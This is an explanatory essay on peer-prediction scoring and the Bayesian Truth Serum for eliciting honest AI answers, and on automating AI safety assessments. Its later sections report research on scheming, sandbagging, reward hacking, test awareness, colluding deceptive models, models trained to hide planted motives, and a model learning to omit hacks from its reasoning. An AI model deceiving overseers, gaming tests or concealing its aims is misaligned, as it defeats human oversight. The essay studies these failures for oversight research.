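The simplest scheme pays people for agreeing, but this gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a poor one 45%. A buyer who dislikes the product will think it is probably poor, but will still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer likes it. If the buyer earns money only when the two reports match, they can expect to earn more by claiming to have liked it.

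*Peer prediction* fixes this by changing the payment. The buyer still reports only "liked it" or "disliked it". The organizer uses that report to forecast what another buyer will say, giving "liked it" a probability of 71% after a favorable report and 54% after an unfavorable one. The organizer then pays the first buyer based on the probability the forecast gave to the second buyer's actual report, using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by giving their real probabilities. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability.

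A buyer who disliked the product and admits it can expect

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

whereas one who claims to have liked it can expect

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

Honest reports pay more, even though the other buyer will probably disagree. The organizer can add a constant to the scores so that nobody loses money, or multiply them until they outweigh the effort of trying the product or a bribe from its maker.

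The result depends on three conditions. Buyers with different experiences must have different expectations about the next buyer, and the organizer must know the probabilities, perhaps from years of past ratings. The other buyer must also be honest, so honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behavior.

Miller and colleagues also describe a case that their method can't handle. An employee has an opinion about a plan and some idea of what the boss thinks of it. If the organizer scores the employee's report by how well it predicts the boss's, no formula can elicit only the employee's own opinion, and the employee becomes at least partly a yes-man. An AI system that can guess what other models will answer is in much the same position.

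### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the organizer to know the probabilities. Lehmann (2024) quotes its purpose, to "elicit truthful subjective data in situations where objective truth is unknowable". Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k then receives

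score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. The first part is the *information score*, which is positive when an answer is more common than respondents predicted. The second part, the *prediction score*, compares the respondent's own predictions yⱼ with the actual shares. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

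Suppose that 100 clinicians read the conversation about the job. Thirty accept the AI's interpretation, but the clinicians predicted an average of 20%. Accepting it earns an information score of ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41, and rejecting it earns ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13. With α = 1, a clinician who predicted 20% acceptance also loses 0.03 for the error in that prediction, while one who predicted 5% loses 0.32.

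The minority answer earns more because it is more common than the respondents predicted. To see why this encourages honesty, suppose all the clinicians start out thinking it equally likely that 10% or 30% of their colleagues would accept the interpretation. A clinician who accepts it takes their own view as evidence for the higher figure, and now expects 25% to accept. One who rejects it expects about 19%. Each clinician therefore expects their own view to be more common than the others predict. The table shows each clinician's expected information score if there are many respondents and the others are honest.

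| Clinician's real view | Expected score for answering "accept" | Expected score for answering "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Rejects | −0.20 | 0.01 |

The calculation requires clinicians to start with the same beliefs, called a *shared prior*, and to draw the same conclusions from the same reaction. It also requires enough respondents that one answer hardly changes the averages. Even then, honesty is not the only equilibrium. If every clinician reversed their answer and predictions, they would all earn the same scores as before.

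Researchers have since proposed many other methods, and Lehmann suggests that the simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

### Surprisingly common but false

The score of 0.41 shows that more clinicians accept the interpretation than their colleagues expected. Perhaps those 30 noticed that the user's complaints began when the colleague arrived, and expected most others to miss it. But the score could be the same if a popular training course had just taught the 30 to look for sibling rivalry, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

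In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing whichever answer is more common than people predicted. Here that would mean accepting the interpretation, although 70% of the clinicians reject it. According to MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page, researchers have applied Prelec's ideas to chess, medical diagnosis, political forecasts and judgments of art. They can later count how often the surprisingly common answer was right for forecasts, but not for the resignation.

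### Judging stronger models with weaker ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, adapted peer prediction to language models. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns

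ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 20%, the answer scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and the expert never has to decide whose answer is right.

The idea is that someone who knows more can often predict the mistakes of someone who knows less. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and people have to say how many times it turns. The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four. People who know this can guess that many others will say three, whereas those who say three are unlikely to foresee the answer four. (The problem appeared on the 1982 SAT, a US college entrance exam, and its authors got it wrong.)

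The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions with known answers, and used those answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings from an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

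Weak experts were also good at spotting deception. AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself, so it gains little from the source. A weak expert relies on the source more, so the difference between an honest answer and a misleading one is larger. They found the same pattern with the question-answering model from the earlier experiment, which had learned to mislead people through training on human approval.

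The results for accuracy varied much more. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to get slightly lower scores than wrong ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. For general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. The weak results outside science are discouraging for claims about motives, which are more like questions in the humanities than problems in physics.

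### Using peer scores to train and control AI agents

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum as a training reward. A model received a true-or-false question from a user who pressed for a particular answer. It wrote a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer. Each response's reward was its truth serum score. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. A reward for correct answers did no better.

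Accuracy improved because the model had often known the answer but given way to the user. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the method draws out the model's belief, which may be wrong. If the model believed a popular misconception about why people resign, the same training would teach it to stick to it when a user objected.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider AI agents that act as well as answer questions, and whose preferences and abilities are unknown. In one of their examples, retold here as a story about software, two agents inspect an update that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, both see a green light. If it is faulty, one of them, chosen at random, sees a red light. People want the agents to install the update only if it is safe, but each agent prefers to install it either way.

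An agent that sees red knows that the other sees green, while one that sees green thinks the other has a two-thirds chance of seeing green too. The designer uses a proper scoring rule to score each agent's report by how well the probabilities it implies predict the other's report. If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees green expects a score of 5/9 for reporting green and 1/3 for reporting red, and one that sees red expects 1 for reporting red and 7/9 for reporting green. A second part of the reward cancels the agent's benefit from installing, and an unlimited penalty deters any action other than the one the designer prescribed.

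Bergemann and colleagues prove that such peer scores can, in principle, produce any behavior the agents are capable of. The proof requires that agents of different types have different expectations about the others, that the designer knows those expectations, and that rewards can be as large as necessary. Knowing the expectations is hard when nobody fully understands the agents' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues' method avoids this requirement by having an expert estimate the probabilities, but the expert's mistakes then affect the scores.

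Agents that interact repeatedly may also learn from earlier scores. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends peer scoring to repeated interactions, but the extension works only if introducing the scores does not change what agents learn or how they behave later.

### Answers that coordinate without informing

Suppose every buyer in the product example always reports "liked it". Each scores ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the only honest one, because a buyer who reports "disliked it" scores ln 0.54 ≈ −0.62. Always reporting "liked it" is therefore an equilibrium with higher scores than honest reporting, even though the reports contain no information about the product.

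Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference buyer at random after the reports are in, and asking an outside expert to investigate suspicious patterns. The organizer can also make the payments add up to zero, so that the buyers can't all gain at once. These measures may deter people from conspiring, but training can push all the AI models toward whatever answer earns the highest reward without any conspiracy.

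Qiu and colleagues' formula rewards a source only for improving the expert's prediction. If everyone always says "liked it", an expert that has learned this pattern will already expect that answer, so giving it earns nothing. But the experts in their experiments could not adapt. With fixed probabilities in the product example, always saying "liked it" would earn about 0.09 per report, compared with an average of 0.015 for honest reporting. In their theory, the experts also earn rewards for accurate predictions, which would remove the advantage of always saying "liked it" if the experts learned quickly enough.

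Deceptive answers can also score higher than honest ones if enough models give them. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when half or more were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored better. A smaller expert was better at favoring honest models, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research.

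Another approach compares two respondents' answers to several similar questions and scores them by how much each one's answers reveal about the other's. A respondent who always gives the same answer scores zero. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that any useful, unbiased score of this type needs at least four pairs of answers if the number of pairs is fixed. The user left only one job, so an overseer would have to pool claims about many users and assume that they are comparable.

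Respondents can also coordinate on something that varies but has nothing to do with the truth. Suppose all clinicians accept every explanation that mentions childhood and reject the rest. One clinician's verdict then perfectly predicts another's. If half the explanations mention childhood, an expert that knows the rule would give each verdict a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, far more than honest but differing opinions about a hard question would receive.

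### Models that make the same mistakes

AI models can also agree on a wrong answer because they learned from similar data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

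*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers up to 349 models, found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors. It also found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models.

Models occasionally share an "error" because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option exam questions that all 37 models had answered incorrectly. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. Some of this agreement was due to flaws in the test, as with the physics problems earlier.

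Asking more models, or asking the same model more times, does little to correct shared errors. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that pooling answers did not consistently improve accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

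Peer prediction may even reward shared errors, because they make one model's answer a better guide to another's. If two models both explain resignations by childhood rivalry, each one's answer will help an expert predict the other's. The truth serum gives no bonus to a mistake that everyone expects, but it gives a positive information score to one that is more common than the models predicted.

### Finding respondents who differ

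The usual remedy is a more varied group of judges, but this is hard to achieve. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Choosing models from different families did not reliably help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. The cause could be similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the people who supplied the labels, but the data were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

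*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recommends using models that reason differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to look for such models. It predicts which pairs will fail together, based on differences in how they seem to generate answers. Developers can also remove groups of similar judges. When Hossain and colleagues did so, the majority vote became correct on 150 of 319 questions it had got wrong, but they needed the correct answers to do this.

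The study of Colombian law recommends using better individual models or giving models reliable sources. For the resignation, the sources could be the user's messages and employment records. Qiu and colleagues suggest adding people to the group, which might help if people make different mistakes from the models. An overseer could also recruit therapists from several schools of therapy, so they don't all share one theory.

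But variety can undermine the conditions that make honesty the best policy. Clinicians from different schools are likely to have different expectations about what their colleagues will say, so they don't share a prior. Ideally, respondents would share expectations about one another but make different mistakes, yet training that gives people common expectations tends to give them common mistakes too. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately the best policy if the group is large enough, its members' priors differ only to a limited degree, and everyone comes from the same broad population.

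Peer scoring also undervalues knowledge that only one respondent has. Qiu and colleagues point out that a fact nobody else knows doesn't help predict anyone else's answer, so a respondent who realizes this has no incentive to report it. Suppose the user joins a panel of AI models and says they left because the commute had doubled, which they never mentioned in the conversation. If the models all blame rivalry with the colleague, the user's answer will probably score lowest, even if it is the only true one.

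## AI-written assessments of whether an AI is safe

People also need to judge claims about the motives of AI systems. A model may behave well in tests because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it is hiding other aims until it has more freedom. Bowkis and colleagues call a model *scheming* if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which excludes a model that only cheats on a test now and then. Asking a model whether it is scheming helps little, since a scheming model would deny it. AI companies already use other AI systems to help investigate, and those systems may eventually write the final assessment.

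### The plan to automate alignment research

*Alignment research* studies how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. According to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), the main reason to hand much of it to AI agents is that human researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up if AI begins to speed up its own development.

Bowkis and colleagues sketch how this might work. Agent N and human researchers study the next model, Agent N+1, and produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the risk looks low enough, the developers release Agent N+1 and use it to assess Agent N+2. At first, people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence, while the agents write code and run experiments. Later, the agents also propose the research and draft the assessments,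 and people act more like a funder reviewing the results of a grant.

Each assessment depends on the earlier ones, because a scheming AI that wrongly passes will help to assess its successor. If each assessment is right 98% of the time when all the earlier ones were right, ten in a row will all be right only about 82% of the time.

Companies have automated parts of this work. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, but that people were still involved and the whole process had not become significantly faster.

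### How honest agents could get it wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI agents with no hidden aims could write a safety assessment that is convincing and wrong. They set aside the possibilities that scheming agents might sabotage the research or that nobody might find a way to make the next model safe.

Nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure proxies, such as how honestly the model answers test questions or whether a safety technique works on a weaker model. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. How reassuring this result is depends partly on whether the model could detect that the situations were staged. Bowkis and colleagues consider judgments of this kind, about how much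 a test result shows, hard to supervise.

Training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and agents also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save an experiment in a file called "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher is unlikely to do. The model under test can then read the name and recognize the test. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully, and may later invent the measures of safety that other agents try to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect every study that used it.

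Later experiments may not correct these errors in time, because the experiment that exposes them could be the release of a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do this work reliably the first time, and that training on human approval alone cannot teach them to.

The argument shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Its examples of present-day errors, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, are ones that people caught, and such errors may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

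Detected cheating may fall because models have become more honest or because they have learned to cheat less visibly, so it matters how evaluators detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that the evaluation automatically registers when a model takes one. The count doesn't depend on a person or an AI judge noticing the cheat, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

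### Ten tests that share an assumption

A safety assessment has to combine many results, and correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion if they depend on one another. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of scheming before any tests. A safe model always passes a test, and a scheming one passes half the time. The model passes ten tests. If they are independent, a schemer would manage this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so

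P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.2 × 0.00098) / (0.2 × 0.00098 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.00024

or about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten tests assume that the model cannot recognize a test. This assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a schemer passes everything. A schemer's chance of passing all ten is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming becomes

P(scheming | ten passes) = (0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.025

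or about 2.5%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Adding more tests of the same kind could never bring it below 2.4%. Reducing the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would bring it down to about 0.3%. Someone who examined the tests one at a time would hardly notice the problem, because a schemer's chance of passing any single test has risen only from 50% to 55%.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Results can also depend on one another because the agents that produced them share training data or the human reviewers share biases. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a second model's assessment may add less evidence than it seems to.

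Comparing results two at a time can miss dependencies among them. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third reports whether the tosses match, any two of the three results are independent, but together any two determine the third. AI debate doesn't yet solve this problem.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people would have less to check. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But studies that reproduce the original conclusions could also reproduce an assumption that all of them rest on.

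Researchers can investigate the assumption about recognizing tests. Leike says that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of it and also behaved better. Anthropic also examined its models' internal workings, and Leike's best guess is that awareness of being tested accounts for only a small part of the improvement in their behavior during 2025.

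### Why some researchers are more hopeful

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, because at first they would have to judge only work at the level of the best human experts, not the work of a superintelligence. If people could have solved alignment without AI, they must be able to recognize good human research on it.

Judging a piece of work often involves judging whoever produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent that much detail. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence from a superintelligent suspect. An assessment by an AI agent may likewise deserve less trust than the same text by a colleague whose motives the reader knows.

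Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check with measurements, experiments or mathematics. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because, as in philosophy, people can only judge it by thinking about it, and they have a weaker record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith would automate the experimental research first and use it to test ways of judging conceptual research. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, since they want AI to do biology and plan business strategy, and that work is hard to judge too.

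Experimental research also requires difficult judgments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent looking for bad behavior has to decide which behavior to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. These decisions affect what the experiment can show.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that mistakes may do more harm in safety research. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after trusting a false safety assessment. A reader commenting on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong added that revenue eventually shows whether AI capabilities are improving, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgment. Alignment research might therefore be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research.

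Leike is optimistic partly because of Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the result. The company's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also describes most language models of the time as pretty well aligned. But Leike warns that many current methods require people to understand what models write, and says that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025.

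Leike suggests letting AI agents that lack good judgment about what to study try many ideas, keep the promising ones, and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. A reader of Leike's post replied that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that a field that relied on one model would lose this protection. Repeating an experiment guards against a lucky result, but having the same model repeat it with the same method is like adding more tests to the ten above without examining the assumption they share.

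### Planting a motive and looking for it

Researchers can give a model a secret motive and then test whether auditors find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two such audits from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In the other, auditors who could see only what the models wrote failed to identify those that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below their ability.

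Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor because people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and others subtly favored Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half the versions learned their behavior from sample conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the versions not to confess.

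The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if another AI model judged at least one guess to be right. The table shows the auditor's success rate with ordinary chat and with three of the tools the researchers added.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations from another automated audit | 30.9% |
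| Chat and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

The most successful tool used a helper model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under audit then continued outside its usual chat format. These continuations may contain information that the model has learned to withhold in conversation.

Honesty steering shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. It made models report faults they did not have, so the auditor followed false leads. Like the sodium amytal interview in the Ramona case, honesty steering can draw out more admissions without ensuring that they are true.

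Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The auditor's success rate averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest kind of model but 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on average they made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

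The auditor sometimes had the evidence and failed to use it. One model hid its failure on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the tests. A tool that reads activations picked up features related to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These rates suggest that an audit that finds nothing should give developers little reassurance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden aim, and an auditor detects 22% of such aims and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim falls only to about 16%. With a detection rate of 58%, it falls to about 10%.

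Real auditors will sometimes raise false alarms. The results do not show how often this auditor would flag a model with no hidden behavior, because every model in the study had a planted one and the auditor always had to make ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training. Some of the planted behaviors, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than motives.

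### Running the same situation again

Developers can rerun a model's decision as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person's past decision. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a log file after failing a test, and an AI-written assessment explains that the agent was tidying up. Developers can restore the situation just before the deletion and run it 100 times with the failure in the log and 100 times with a success in its place. If the agent deletes the log in 40 of the runs with a failure but only 3 of the runs with a success, tidying up is a poor explanation for the deletion.

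The result would still be consistent with several motives. The agent may want a better grade, or it may think a record of a failed test would confuse the user. Developers could tell it that the grader rewards complete logs and see whether it stops deleting such records. The experiment with OpenAI's o3 made a similar comparison by changing what the model believed about its grader. But a schemer that recognized the reruns as tests might behave well in all of them.

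Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out a plan by the research organization Transluce to use such experiments on a large scale. Transluce wants to train an AI assistant that can turn a question about another model into a Python program and predict what the program will find. One program looks for sandbagging:

1. It generates 20 tasks of a chosen kind, such as moderately difficult coding tasks.
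2. The model does each task twice, once with the label "SAFETY EVAL" and once without it.
3. A judge model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the unlabeled replies scored more than 1.5 points higher on average.

The assistant would also learn to work backward by suggesting kinds of task on which the gap would be that large. A person could then run the program to check a suggestion.

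Steinhardt says the training data can never be "wrong" because running the program supplies the correct answer, but that answer is correct only for the question the program encodes. As with a theorem in Lean, someone has to decide whether the formal version matches what people want to know. The sandbagging program, for example, relies on the judge model's ratings and would miss a model that recognized safety tests without the label.

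Steinhardt also wants to ask whether a model has an objective that it would not disclose. This question is much harder to express as a program. The plan rests on the hypothesis that programs of this kind can express every well-defined question about a model's behavior. Even if that is true, people may struggle to agree on what counts as a hidden objective.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

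Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Bowkis and colleagues say that bad behavior in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models state their intentions in this reasoning. But training can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as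 often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

An overseer who counted only the words about hacking would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose as much as the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, so reading its reasoning remained useful. Dragan and Popa cite this result as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

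Google could detect the unmentioned hacks because they left signs in the model's solutions. If a model had learned not to write about a hidden aim and had not yet acted on it, neither its reasoning nor its solutions would reveal the aim.
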